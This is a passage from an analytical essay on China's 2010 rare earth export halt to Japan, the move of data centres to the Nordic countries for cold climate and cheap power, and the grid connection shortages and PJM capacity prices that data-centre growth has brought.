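By the late 1990s Chinese producers were fighting price wars, and the government wanted fewer mines, less pollution and more processing at home. It introduced quotas on production and exports, ended the tax refund in 2005 and taxed exports from 2007. The export quotas made rare earths cheaper inside China than outside, as Rod Eggert of the Colorado School of Mines told Michigan Public (2025). That gave foreign manufacturers a reason to move there, and some Japanese companies did. The government cut the 2010 export quota by about 40%, to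 just over 30,000 tonnes, and announced much of the cut in July.

On 7 September 2010 a Chinese trawler collided with two Japanese coast guard ships near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims as the Diaoyu. Japan arrested the captain. China called off official meetings and, after Japan extended his detention on 19 September, detained four Japanese citizens. On 21 September Japanese companies began reporting that Chinese ports had stopped loading rare earths bound for Japan. Japan released the captain a few days later. Some shipments resumed at the end of the month, but traders complained of delays until mid-November, and some cargoes for Europe and the United States were also late.

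Rare earth prices rose steeply. Cerium, a cheap rare earth used to polish glass, went from $4.15 a kilogram in January 2010 to a peak of $150.55, according to the website Human Progress. But the sharpest rise came in the summer of 2011, more than six months after shipments to Japan had resumed, so the smaller export quota and panic buying probably explain it better than the halt does.

### Was there an embargo?

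China has always denied cutting off exports to Japan. The evidence against this denial comes largely from traders. All 31 rare earth companies that replied to the Japanese trade ministry in October 2010 reported trouble importing the materials. Some faced new paperwork they could not complete, and 35% said Chinese customs had refused their exports. Vekasi warns that Japanese companies had reason to exaggerate, but Wang and colleagues cite evidence that is harder to dismiss. Traders said that even Chinese producers with plenty of unused quota had been discouraged from exporting. On 26 September the Chinese commerce minister suggested that companies might be holding back shipments out of patriotism. In 2012 an article in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, acknowledged that China had halted shipments.

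The main argument against an embargo comes from Japanese customs records. Johnston (2013), in *How New and Assertive Is China's New Assertiveness?*, looked at imports of six categories of rare earths through four ports, which gave him 24 figures a month. He wrote that if there was an embargo, it was "a very ragged one". Of these figures, 46% rose from August to September, 17% from September to October and 41% from October to November, whereas a central order should have made nearly all of them fall together. In about two-thirds of cases, a fall in one category at one port was unrelated to what happened elsewhere.

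This is good evidence against a complete and uniform ban. It is weaker evidence against an informal slowdown, which could easily vary between customs offices. September's figures also include three weeks before the reported halt, and ships that had already sailed would have kept arriving for several days afterward.

*The 31st Global Trade Alert Report* (Fritz and Evenett, 2023) also found no embargo in United Nations trade data. Fritz and Evenett could not trace the source of a US congressional chart showing a collapse in shipments that October and November. But they measured imports by value, which would not change if tonnage halved while the price doubled. *What exactly is the panic in Critical Minerals about?* (Parsons, de Vanssay and Zhang, 2026) reports that the largest monthly falls in Chinese exports from 2010 to 2019 were to Australia, not Japan.

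SMM's *Japan Rare Earths Imports from China Plunge in Nov* (2010) gives tonnages from Japanese government data, and these do show a steep fall. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Month in 2010 | Japan's imports from China (tonnes) | China's share of Japan's imports | Imports from elsewhere (tonnes, approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 2,246 | 61% | 1,400 |
| October | 1,278 | 68% | 600 |
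| November | 634 | 54% | 540 |

Japan's rare earth imports from China fell by 72% in two months. But its imports from other countries fell even faster in October, which a Chinese embargo would not explain unless some of that material originally came from China. China's yearly export quota was also running out, so exports might have dropped late in the year without any dispute, though industry observers had expected the quota to last at least until late October.

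Chinese officials probably did hold back shipments for a few weeks, further reducing exports that the quota had already cut. It is unclear who gave the order. The territorial conflict came before the one over minerals. Neither country wanted the islands for their rare earths, and China at most used the metals as leverage to free the captain. Japan released him, but it still administers the islands and bought several of them from their private owner in 2012.

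### Why Lynas survived and Molycorp did not

Japan's trade ministry offered about 42 billion yen ($513 million) in subsidies to cut reliance on China by a third. Of the 160 projects that qualified, 65 were meant to reduce or replace rare earths, 62 to recycle them, and only seven to find new suppliers. Companies could reduce their use of the metals sooner than anyone could open a mine. Some glass makers, for example, replaced cerium with zirconium in their polishing powders. Companies also drew on stocks, and smugglers continued to bring some material out of China.

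The main investment in new supply went to Lynas, an Australian company with a mine at Mount Weld in Western Australia and a separation plant under construction in Malaysia. In 2011 the state resources agency JOGMEC and the trading house Sojitz agreed to provide $250 million, mostly as loans, in return for long-term deliveries to Japan. The Malaysian plant began producing in early 2013, more than two years after the halt ended.

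The United States, the European Union and Japan challenged China's export restrictions at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2012. China argued that the restrictions protected the environment and conserved a limited resource. WTO judges rejected that defence in 2014, and China dropped its quotas and export taxes the following year. The case concerned published rules, so it offered little protection against an undeclared slowdown at the ports. The ruling also came late, as prices had been falling since 2011.

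The fall in prices ruined Molycorp, which had sold shares to the public in 2010 and begun a $1.7 billion modernisation of Mountain Pass, counting on high prices. In 2015 it filed for bankruptcy protection and shut the mine again. Lynas also came close to collapse, but its Japanese lenders eased the terms of their loans. It is hard to isolate the effect of financing from only two companies, which also differed in ore and technical problems. Still, Lynas's lenders wanted the metal more than a quick return, and Molycorp's investors had no reason to. When a new owner revived Mountain Pass after 2017, it at first sent its concentrate to China for separation.

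Estimates of how far Japan's dependence fell vary with the starting point. Vekasi found that China supplied more than 90% of Japan's rare earth imports by weight between 2005 and 2010, and about 60% in early 2018. Ifri-CIGS (2012) calculated a direct share of 82% for 2010, which would make the fall smaller. Quartz put the share at 58% after a decade. All these figures combine the different rare earths, so they are a poor guide to Japan's dependence for dysprosium and terbium, which are much harder to get outside China. They also miss some indirect dependence, because many of the rare earths Japan bought from Vietnam had come from Chinese mines.

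### Markets adjust, and new producers fail

Many economists concluded from the 2010 episode that markets adjust. Gholz and Hughes (2021) use it as an example in *Market structure and economic sanctions*, and Parsons and colleagues expect Chinese dominance to decline largely with or without government help. *Trade and industrial policy in supply chains*, a working paper revised in March 2026, gives evidence for this view. It links China's 2010 restrictions to new technology in foreign industries that used rare earths, which in some cases left those industries better off.

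But Japan was responding to politics as well as to the market. Vekasi compared Japanese and American imports from 2005 to 2014 in a statistical model that separated the political shock from quotas and prices. Both countries faced similar market conditions, but only Japan, which had experienced the halt, diversified aggressively. American imports became more varied until 2012 and then partly slipped back. Japan's diversification took public money and years of diplomacy, and it mostly changed where the metal came from. When China openly restricted exports to Japan in January 2026, Japan still could not quickly replace key processing and manufacturing steps, according to RSIS's *Rare Earth and Southeast Asia* (2026).

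Mining investors and defence planners concluded from Molycorp that new producers fail once prices fall. Wang and colleagues therefore want governments to keep alternative suppliers alive, even if doing so looks uneconomic. Lynas shows that this can work. But the Molycorp example can also mislead people into treating low prices as a Chinese weapon. Prices collapsed partly because buyers had learned to use less rare earth metal, and because China could not control its own illegal miners. A government that guarantees a high price may end up paying for metal that manufacturers no longer need.

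China's failure to control prices in this episode led its government to tighten its grip on the industry, according to Yang, a political scientist at National Chengchi University in Taiwan. It closed illegal mines and merged the producers, eventually into two state-owned groups with strict production quotas. With fewer companies to supervise, it could restrict exports more precisely than in 2010.

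## Data centres move north for cold and cheap power, 2009–2024

Moving data over a long distance is much cheaper than moving electricity. Anne Graf, who promoted northern Sweden to data-centre companies, put the difference at five to ten times in The Barents Observer's *Facebook and green energy key to economic boom* (2016). From 2009, American internet companies acted on that difference by putting some of their computers near Nordic rivers. These were voluntary access deals, and the Nordic governments competed to host the buildings.

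### Why the companies came

In March 2009 Google bought a 60-year-old paper mill at Hamina, on Finland's south-eastern coast. It paid $52 million and spent another $200 million on the conversion, according to Silicon UK's *Green Google's Sea Change In Data Centre Design*. Google reused the mill's granite seawater tunnel to cool the data centre, which opened in September 2011. Google told the trade site DatacenterDynamics that it chose Hamina for its energy infrastructure, land and workforce. It didn't mention the cold sea, which may have been an added benefit more than a reason for the choice.

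In October 2011 Facebook announced its first data centre outside the United States, a 120 MW site at Luleå, Sweden, about 100 km south of the Arctic Circle. *Arctic chill brings Facebook data center to Sweden* (Associated Press, 2011) reported that the company wanted the cold climate, nearby hydropower and faster service for its European users. The Swedish government offered 103 million kronor ($16 million) towards the project. The first building opened in June 2013.

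Verne Global, a London company that rents out data-centre space, opened a site on a former NATO base at Keflavik in Iceland in February 2012. Its chief executive, Jeff Monroe, said in fDi Intelligence's *Playing it cool pays off for Iceland* that Iceland "just happened" to meet all the company's criteria after a global search. One attraction was that Icelandic utilities would fix low prices for 15 years or longer, according to Scientific American's *Can Iceland's Renewables Power the Web?*. Few places could offer that. Verne's customers included BMW and Colt Telecom. The Danish weather service also chose Iceland for a new supercomputer because of its plentiful green power and a climate that would help cool the machine all year, Communications of the ACM reported.

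Norway's best-known early sites also reused old buildings. The operator Green Mountain moved into a former NATO ammunition depot on the island of Rennesøy, and then to Rjukan, an industrial town where the company Hydro had scaled down production in the early 1990s. The Norwegian Ministry of Trade, Industry and Fisheries' 2018 strategy, *Powered by Nature*, advertised hydropower, a stable cold climate and political stability. Mills, military bases and shrinking factory towns often also have strong, unused grid connections, which probably mattered more than the promotional material suggests.

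Tax mattered less in the first siting decisions than in the later competition. Norway cut its electricity tax for large data centres in January 2016. Few sites reached the required 5 MW, so it lowered the threshold to 0.5 MW a year later. Its 2018 budget also exempted production equipment at these sites from property tax. Sweden followed in 2017, more than three years after Facebook arrived in Luleå. A government inquiry had warned that neighbouring countries had lower energy prices, and Sweden cut the tax for data centres from 32.5 öre per kilowatt-hour to about half an öre. This saved them around €30 per MWh, although parts of the north already paid less tax.

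The Swedish tax cut offers little support for the policy. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Poorly prepared initiative on reduced energy tax for data centres* (2022) found that it had cost 1.3 billion kronor by 2021 and had mostly gone to a few large companies. The government had expected 235 companies to benefit, but only 80 did, and it had attached no conditions on energy efficiency or the reuse of heat. Johansson, Kriström and Falck's *Assessing the welfare effects of electricity tax exemptions in general equilibrium* (2023) found that the country gains only if a 1% fall in the tax raises data centres' electricity use by about 1% or more. Their estimate was well below that, though they are cautious because nobody had collected the necessary data before 2017. They also found that foreign-owned centres were more likely to get the tax cut, and Sweden can seldom tax the profits of multinationals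 effectively.

### What the host towns received

The towns got a lot of construction work but few permanent jobs. At Hamina, more than 2,000 people worked on the conversion, and about 90 stayed to run the site. The Associated Press reported in *Google to expand its Finnish data center* (2012) that Google expected a €150 million expansion to add 25 jobs, which works out to €6 million of investment per job.

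Company-funded studies give much larger numbers. One, commissioned by Google, credited the Hamina site with an average of 1,600 jobs a year. Boston Consulting Group, working for Facebook, credited Luleå with 900. Sverdlik (2014), in *Study*, described these 900 as direct jobs, while The Barents Observer counted both direct and indirect ones. The Barents Observer's reading is more plausible, since about 100 people worked at the data centre in 2016. With 100 permanent jobs, the Swedish state aid came to roughly a million kronor per job. Johansson and colleagues object that such studies leave out opportunity costs, since builders would have found other work and other customers would have used the power.

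In those years, some ten data centres followed Facebook to the Luleå region, the town's population growth doubled to about 600 people a year, and apartment prices doubled in three years. But a few hundred data-centre jobs can hardly explain a housing boom of that size in a town of 76,000. Supporters had a stronger argument that Facebook's name made the town easier to sell to other investors.

The clearest figures on tax revenue come from Norway, where the Government's 2025 strategy, *The data centre industry*, summarises calculations by the consultancy Menon.

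| Green Mountain site | People working there, 2024 | Tax since operations began | Share to central government | Share to the municipality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rennesøy (since 2013) | 80 | NOK 210 million | NOK 177 million | NOK 27 million |
| Rjukan (since 2014) | 77 | NOK 80 million | NOK 63 million | NOK 14 million |

The municipality around Rennesøy therefore received a little over 2 million kroner a year, about the cost of a few teachers. The national government collected roughly four-fifths of the tax, while the municipality supplied the land and some of its grid capacity. Still, 77 jobs matter much more in Rjukan, a small town that had lost much of its industry, than they would near Stavanger.

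### How free cooling works

Free cooling means removing the servers' heat with fans or pumps alone and leaving the compressors off, because the surroundings are already cold enough.

At Luleå, fans draw in outdoor air and push it through filters to the servers. In winter, operators can mix in some warm exhaust air, because very cold, dry air is bad for electronics. Facebook also used part of the heat to warm its office (The Next Web, 2013). Servers can usually take air at up to about 27°C, and Luleå's summer highs rarely pass 25°C. Verne Global's first hall in Iceland used only fans for cooling. A century of local temperature records showed that the outside air would stay well within the servers' limits, and the company guaranteed a PUE of 1.2 or lower, according to Forrester's *Verne Global And Colt Technology Show A Zero Carbon Data Center*.

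The Hamina data centre is cooled with seawater, which is pumped from the tunnel and filtered four times before it enters a heat exchanger. There, thin metal walls separate it from the fresh water that has cooled the servers. Heat passes through the metal but the two streams never mix, so salt cannot corrode the pipes inside the building.

A cold climate is less of an advantage when liquid cools the chips directly. AI processors now produce so much heat in so little space that air cannot remove it fast enough. Operators therefore pump liquid through a metal plate on top of each chip. A litre of water absorbs thousands of times as much heat as a litre of air for the same rise in temperature, so even warm water keeps the chip within its temperature limits. In January 2026 Nvidia said its new Rubin systems could run on water at 45°C. Water that warm can release its heat into outdoor air at 30°C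 or 35°C through a large radiator with fans, and most of the world is cooler than that for most of the year.

A northern site still has a slight advantage because it can use smaller radiators and slower fans, and it can more easily cool equipment that depends on air. The weather mattered far more to the companies that went north around 2010, because their servers were air-cooled.

### Why northern power was cheap

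Northern Sweden and Norway have big rivers and few people. The Lule River's hydropower stations have a capacity of 4,200 MW, and in 2016 half of their output left the region. The lines to the south have limited capacity, so the electricity market is divided into price zones. Each zone has one wholesale price, which differs from its neighbours' only when the lines between them are full.

Suppose a northern zone can produce 8 GW of hydropower, uses 4 GW itself and can send 3 GW south. The remaining gigawatt has no buyer, so producers cut their prices or save the water for later, and the northern price falls below the southern one. If a 1 GW data centre then opens in the north, it uses up the surplus, and the price rises towards the southern level for everyone in the zone. Low prices caused by a transmission bottleneck can therefore disappear as large customers arrive.

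Sweden introduced its four electricity price zones five days after Facebook announced its choice of Luleå, so the company cannot have chosen the site for its low zone price. Johansson and colleagues note that price differences between the zones were negligible until about the middle of 2021, when northern prices became markedly lower. European gas prices began to soar that year, and southern Sweden trades more power with the continent than the north does. The first companies found power that was inexpensive by European standards across the whole region and plentiful close to their sites.

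Iceland's surplus electricity is even harder to export, because no power cable connects the island to another country. Its power companies long ago began exporting electricity indirectly, by selling it to aluminium smelters that ship their metal abroad. Selling power to data centres followed the same approach.

### What cold, cheap power and speed are worth

A site with 100 MW of computers at full load draws 140 MW at a PUE of 1.4, while a cold site with a PUE of 1.1 draws 110 MW. The cold site saves 30 MW, or about 263 GWh a year, worth about $13 million at $50 per MWh. For 1 GW of computers at 90% load, the saving is about $118 million a year.

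Cheap power is worth more than cold. A one-gigawatt data centre running at 90% load uses 7.9 TWh a year, so a price $50 per MWh lower saves about $390 million a year. A $50 gap is a generous assumption, since Sweden's 2017 tax cut, one of the largest incentives of the period, was worth a little over $25 per MWh.

Both amounts look small next to the cost of an AI campus. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, estimated in August 2025 that a gigawatt costs $50–60 billion to build and equip. If it costs $50 billion in 2026, including $35 billion for chips and other computing equipment, cheap power saves 0.8% of the investment each year and cold saves 0.2%. In 2011, Luleå's officials expected Facebook's 120 MW site to cost up to $760 million, or about $6 million per megawatt, so the same cheap power would have saved 6% a year. That estimate covers construction and probably leaves out the servers,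 which somewhat exaggerates the contrast, but the electricity bill clearly matters less now that AI chips have made the computers so expensive.

The cost of delay depends on what the company has already bought. If a finished $50 billion campus sits without power for a year, its computing equipment, which has a five-year life, loses $7 billion in value, and financing the campus at a 10% cost of capital adds $5 billion. If the company delays its chip order and only the buildings stand idle, the delay costs $1.5 billion in financing plus the profit the company would have made that year.

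| Advantage of a 1 GW site | Each year | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| Cold (PUE of 1.1 instead of 1.4) | $118 million | $0.9 billion |
| Power cheaper by $50 per MWh | $394 million | $3.0 billion |
| Connection a year earlier, chips not yet bought | one-off | $1.5 billion plus lost profit |
| Connection a year earlier, chips already installed | one-off | $12 billion |

The first two values are total savings over 15 years, discounted at 10% a year. Quick connection is usually worth most, followed by cheap power, and cold is worth far less. Once the chips are installed, a three-month wait for a connection costs as much as cheap electricity saves in 15 years. Cheap power may be worth more than quick connection if a company plans well, buys its chips late and would have earned little in the lost year. This helps to explain why cheap power mattered more to the companies that moved north around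 2010, when demand for computing was less urgent.

A cold climate is more valuable where the grid operator limits the connection, because a lower PUE leaves more of the available power for computing. With a limit of 1 GW, lowering PUE from 1.4 to 1.1 frees about 0.2 GW for computing. But 1.4 is high for a new site. Google's data centres average about 1.1 across all climates, so a well-designed building in a warm country is at much less of a disadvantage than this comparison suggests. If the real PUE gap is 0.1, a cold climate saves about $39 million a year.

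Promoters of Arctic sites put the value of cold much higher. *Greenland Could Become New Frontier for Oil and Data Centers* (Trapnell, Newsweek, December 2026) quotes Robert Price, whose company is looking for oil in Greenland, as saying that cooling accounts for "nearly 40 percent" of a typical data centre's energy use. He was supporting AI data centres in Greenland, such as the one developers plan at Kangerlussuaq.

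His figure implies a PUE of at least 1.6, even if cooling is the only overhead. At a PUE of 1.4, all overhead takes 29% of the electricity, and at 1.1 it takes 9%. The IEA's 2025 report on energy and AI put cooling at about 7% in efficient hyperscale data centres, the very large ones that technology companies run for themselves, and at over 30% in less efficient ones that ordinary companies run. So "nearly 40 percent" may be true of an old server room, but not of anything a developer would build in 2026. Even if it were true, the ranking would not change, because going from a PUE of 1.67 to 1.1 would save about $220 million a year per gigawatt of computers, well below the $390 million from cheap power.

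### Cryptocurrency miners and the first limits

Bitcoin miners came north for the same reasons as Facebook and brought even fewer jobs. Mining relies on proof of work, in which computers compete to guess the answer to a puzzle and the winner receives new coins. When the price of Bitcoin rises, more miners join, the puzzle gets harder, and each coin takes more electricity to produce. A coin is worth the same wherever it is mined, so miners look for the cheapest power. KnC Miner started in a disused army helicopter hangar in Boden, near Luleå. It was planning its fourth data centre there in early 2016 but went bankrupt a few months later.

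The conflict over Bitcoin mining became serious in 2021, when China banned it and miners looked for new sites. Between April and August that year, the industry's electricity use in Sweden grew by several hundred per cent to an annual rate of 1 TWh, a constant draw of about 114 MW and close to what Facebook had planned for Luleå. In the Swedish Financial Supervisory Authority's *Crypto-assets are a threat to the climate transition*, the heads of that agency and of the Environmental Protection Agency argued that Sweden needed this power for fossil-free steel, batteries and electric transport. They asked the EU to consider banning proof of work and Sweden to stop new mining in the meantime. They acknowledged that miners might move elsewhere and cause more emissions there.

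The EU did not adopt a ban. Sweden acted through the tax system, where it was hard to separate cryptocurrency miners from other data centres. On 1 July 2023 it ended the lower electricity tax for all data centres, though Skatteverket, the tax agency, said that a separate deduction might still apply in some northern municipalities. The government mainly cited the high electricity prices that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the power that industry would need as it gave up fossil fuels.

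Iceland ran short of power in December 2021. A dry spell had left the main utility, Landsvirkjun, with low reservoirs, and it also faced a fault at one power station and a delayed delivery from another producer. Landsvirkjun cut supplies to some smelters, fishmeal factories and data centres, and turned away all new cryptocurrency miners, according to Bloomberg's *Iceland Cuts Power to Industry, Turns Away New Bitcoin Miners*. In 2024 the prime minister, Katrín Jakobsdóttir, said she wanted to put food production ahead of Bitcoin. DatacenterDynamics noted that Iceland's president had recently promoted the country as a home for AI data centres.

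Several Norwegian towns welcomed a data centre and later found that it mined cryptocurrency, used a lot of power and did almost nothing for the local economy. In April 2024 the government announced a law that would make data centres register, so that officials could "close the door on the projects we do not want", as the digitalisation minister, Karianne Tung, put it. She admitted that the state did not know which data centres it had or what they were doing, DatacenterDynamics reported. From outside, a cryptocurrency mine looks much like a hall of AI servers, and both draw power day and night. The rules that took effect in January 2025 require operators to estimate how much of their power goes to mining.

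## Power grids run short of room for data centres, 2019–2026

By the time Norway required data centres to register in 2025, Dublin, Amsterdam and much of the eastern United States had run short of grid connections. Data centres had gathered there mainly for customers, cables and tax rules, and less for cheap power. All three places could get enough electricity over a year to supply them, but had difficulty delivering it at the busiest hour through the wires that served a particular site.

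### Enough electricity, no connection

A region can have spare energy over the year and still be unable to supply a new data centre at peak demand. Suppose its power plants can deliver 10 GW and demand averages 6 GW. The plants could produce about 35 TWh a year more than customers use, and a 1 GW data centre at full load would need a quarter of that. But if demand already reaches 9.5 GW on the coldest evening, the data centre would raise it to 10.5 GW and the operator would have to cut off some customers. The shortfall may last only a few dozen hours a year, but that is enough reason to refuse the connection. A data centre that could switch off or run its own generators during those hours could connect without a new power plant.

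Network capacity is a second limit. A substation can be full while power plants elsewhere stand idle, and operators leave part of each line unused so that the network survives the loss of any one component. According to the IEA, building a transmission line in advanced economies takes four to eight years. A data centre can be running in two to three years, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a study for New Jersey's utility regulator.

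Grid operators have usually served their connection queues in order of arrival. When applying costs little, a developer who wants one 300 MW site can apply in five places and take up 1.5 GW of the queue. The operator cannot easily tell which of these requests is real, and a finished factory can wait behind a data centre that may never be built. In March 2026 the Danish queue held about 60 GW of new demand, compared with national peak demand of around 7 GW.

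Power plants also have to queue. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern US states and Washington, D.C., studied proposed plants one at a time until speculative projects overwhelmed it in the late 2010s. Lahvis and colleagues cite a finding that new gas plants took an average of 7.4 years to go from application to agreement. PJM now studies projects in groups and demands larger deposits as they advance.

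### Ireland

Data centres used 23% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2025, up from 5% in 2015, according to the country's Central Statistics Office. Urban households used 18% in 2025. Data centres accounted for about three-quarters of the growth in Irish consumption over the decade, while all other use rose by 8%.

In November 2021 Ireland's energy regulator told the grid companies to consider, before connecting another data centre, whether the local grid was under strain, whether the site could supply its own power, and whether it could cut its use when the system ran short. The regulator had considered and rejected a national moratorium, but in practice the grid operator, EirGrid, stopped accepting new sites around Dublin and expected to keep refusing them until 2028.

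Electricity consumption by Irish data centres still rose from 4,012 GWh in 2021 to 7,663 GWh in 2025, probably because sites with existing contracts kept adding servers. Annual growth slowed from 31% in 2022 to 10% in both 2024 and 2025. Data centres already used 14% of Irish electricity in 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so AI did not start this dispute.

In December 2025 Ireland's regulator reopened grid access to new data centres, under conditions described in Tu.no's *Danmark, Nederland, Irland og Finland stiller strengere krav til datasentre enn Norge* (2026). Before it takes full power from the grid, a large new data centre must have power plants or batteries on or near the site that can match its maximum draw. Within six years it must also bring about new Irish renewable generation equal to at least 80% of its yearly electricity use.

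For a 100 MW site running at 90% load, the second condition means about 630 GWh a year. Wind turbines that average 30% of their maximum output would need about 240 MW of capacity to supply that, on top of the 100 MW of backup. The policy largely solves the peak problem, since the site can meet its own demand on the worst evening. But most plants in Ireland that can run on demand burn gas, so the policy may move some of the strain from the electricity grid to the gas supply.

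### The Netherlands

In July 2019 Amsterdam and neighbouring Haarlemmermeer stopped approving new data centres because data centres were competing with housing for land and grid capacity. The halt lasted about a year. Amsterdam then let data centres grow again, but only in certain districts, up to a limit on total power and with a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.2 or better.

The national government followed after a dispute over Meta's plan for a very large data centre on farmland at Zeewolde, which Meta dropped in 2022. Since 2023, companies have in practice been able to build new hyperscale centres in only two designated areas, both in the north.

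Dutch data centres used 4.6% of national electricity in 2024, a fifth of the Irish share, so they cannot be the main reason the Dutch grid is full. Solar farms, heat pumps and factories switching from gas also need grid capacity, and by 2025 around 12,000 businesses and institutions were waiting for a new or larger connection. But data centres cluster around Amsterdam, and the national figure does not show their effect on substations there.

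Since January 2026, Dutch grid operators have no longer had to allocate capacity in congested areas mainly by a project's readiness and place in the queue. They can now give priority to security services, basic needs such as housing and schools, and projects that relieve the grid. An ordinary data centre has no such priority, though a large battery beside one might qualify.

### How PJM buys capacity

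PJM serves 67 million people, including those around the world's largest cluster of data centres, in northern Virginia. Besides trading electricity by the hour, it runs auctions that pay power plants to be available at times of peak demand. It normally holds them three years ahead, though delays have shortened that lead time.

PJM forecasts peak demand, then adds a reserve large enough that it expects to cut customers off on only one day in ten years. Plant owners offer capacity, which PJM marks down according to how reliably each type of plant performs under stress. It accepts the cheapest offers first, until they meet a demand curve that PJM has drawn. Every accepted plant receives the same daily price per megawatt throughout the year, and utilities pass the cost on to their customers.

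The demand curve is very steep. In the version that Lahvis and colleagues illustrate, the price is zero when supply reaches 106% of the requirement, half the maximum allowed at 101.5%, and the maximum at 99%. The requirement for 2028/29 is about 156 GW, so a difference of roughly 11 GW in supply moves the price from zero to the maximum.

| Year covered (from June) | Auction held | Price per MW-day | Capacity bought, against PJM's target |
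|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | December 2022 | $28.92 | met |
| 2025/26 | July 2024 | $269.92 | met |
| 2026/27 | July 2025 | $329.17 (capped) | met |
| 2027/28 | December 2025 | $333.44 (capped) | 6,517 MW short |
| 2028/29 | July 2026 | $325.00 (capped) | 6,831 MW short |

PJM (2026) counted only 525 MW of new and upgraded generation in its July 2026 results, which covered $16.4 billion of capacity in total, even though high prices are supposed to attract new plants. Developers face a long queue and a shortage of gas turbines. Global turbine orders stood at 110 GW at the end of 2025, while yearly output was 60–70 GW. The cost of a new gas plant has roughly doubled.

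The auction also guarantees its price for only one year. Using construction costs that are already out of date, PJM calculated that a new gas plant would need $663 to $813 per MW-day in its first year, at least twice the cap. Removing the cap would make new plants more attractive but raise bills years before any of them could open.

The capacity price also does little to discourage data centres. At $325 per MW-day, a 1 GW campus pays about $119 million a year for capacity, compared with $11 million at the 2024/25 price. The annual increase is about 0.2% of a $50 billion investment. Smaller customers are affected more. An energy executive quoted by Utility Dive expected the monthly capacity charge of a 10 MW industrial customer to rise from around $6,000 in 2024 to $70,000 in 2028.

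### How much of the price rise data centres caused

Joseph Bowring, head of PJM's independent market monitor, estimates how much data centres add to capacity costs by comparing each auction with a version that leaves out their load. He attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion bill for 2025/26 to data centres, RTO Insider reported. For 2028/29 he attributed $6.3 billion to them, or 38% of the bill, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). Over the four auctions from 2025/26, the amount attributed to data centres comes to $29.4 billion, or 46% of the total bill.

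The monitor estimates that the 2027/28 auction would have cost $9.9 billion more without the price cap. Lahvis and colleagues calculate that, without a cap, large new loads would have raised the cost of the 2026/27 auction by 278% for 5.1% more capacity.

Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, blame PJM instead. They work at SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells energy forecasts, and rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy. They estimate that the model's errors cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. PJM's modelling choices do matter a great deal. When PJM rates gas plants today, it counts the many failures in the winter storms of 2014 and 2022. Bowring's office argues that those failures are a poor guide to the future because plants are now better prepared, and PJM replies that nobody has shown this.

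Both sides could be largely right, because the curve is so steep. In a region with supply at 104.5% of its requirement and a maximum price of $325, the curve gives a price of about $54. If data centres raise the requirement by 5%, the price jumps to about $291. If faster permits or a more generous model had also added three points of supply, the price would have been $131. Removing the data centres would cut the $291 price by 81%, and adding the supply would cut it by 55%. These percentages add up to more than 100%, so they can't be treated as separate shares of the price.

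PJM expects data centres to account for about 30 of the 32 GW of growth in peak demand between 2024 and 2030. Prices seem unlikely to have risen anything like ninefold without them. The size of the increase also depended on how slowly new plants could come online.

Part of the cost also pays for data centres that nobody has built yet. In summer 2025, the large loads that PJM had forecast for three of its utility areas did not appear, while those in the Chicago area and Dominion's Virginia territory were 14% and 12% above forecast. On 27 November 2026, five states' consumer advocates asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale power markets, to postpone the next auction, due to run from 9 to 15 December. They object that the forecast includes data centres that may never open, according to Liu (2026), in *PJM capacity auction opens December 9*.

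### Who pays and who waits

In March 2026 Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price rises caused by data centres. Bowring says they cannot keep that promise under PJM's current rules. He wants data centres either to contract for their own power plants or to buy capacity in a separate auction under 15-year contracts.

PJM has moved part of the way by proposing a one-off emergency purchase to cover the shortfall. FERC accepted most of the plan in September but suspended it for five months, largely over who should pay. *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026) sets out a new version, which would open in March 2027, offer contracts of up to 15 years and charge utilities according to the growth of large loads in their areas. The purchase may turn out to be small, and much of the shortfall may have come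 from forecasts that were too high. After utilities cut their forecasts, analysts at the bank Jefferies thought the purchase could fall from 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW (Howland, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*, 2026).

Federal rules for connecting large customers are at an earlier stage. FERC regulates transmission and wholesale trade, while states control retail sales and the siting of power plants, so it is unclear who has authority over a data centre that connects directly to a transmission line. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider national rules for customers above 20 MW that connect this way, with faster treatment for those willing to cut their power use. That December FERC ordered PJM to write rules for data centres built beside power plants.

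FERC is also worried about what happens after data centres connect. In July 2024 a fault in northern Virginia made dozens of data centres switch to backup power at once, removing about 1,500 MW of demand from the grid. Two years later FERC set deadlines for data centre reliability standards, according to Howland's *PJM capacity auction results compound 'alarm bells'* (2026).

Local governments have moved faster than the federal government to restrict data centres. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year ban on new data centres in August 2025, and New Orleans and Madison, Wisconsin, followed with pauses in January 2026. In April Maine's legislature passed a moratorium on sites above 20 MW, which would have been the first statewide one. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it made no exception for a project at a former paper mill. The credit rating agency Morningstar DBRS warned in July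 that opposition had already led to the cancellation of some major projects and could make others harder to finance.

Residents object to noise, water use and the loss of farmland as well as to electricity bills, so a moratorium does not prove that the grid is full. A county ban has little effect on regional prices, because a data centre that moves to the next county in PJM's area still counts towards the same capacity auction.

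### China has the power and lacks the chips

China, by contrast, has the power for data centres but struggles to get enough advanced chips to use it. It added around 430 GW of generating capacity in 2024, about twice the total installed in PJM's area, though most of it was wind and solar, which cannot be counted on at peak demand.

The computing a site can do is limited by whichever runs out first:

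computing = the smaller of N × c and (P ÷ PUE) × e

N is the number of chips and c is the computing each can do. P is the size of the grid connection and e is the computing the chips do per unit of power. Suppose a site has a 1 GW connection and a PUE of 1.25, and each chip, with its share of the server, draws 2 kW. The site can then run 400,000 chips. A company that owns 600,000 would need more power to run the other 200,000. If it owned only 100,000, it would use a quarter of the connection, and a second gigawatt would not increase its computing.

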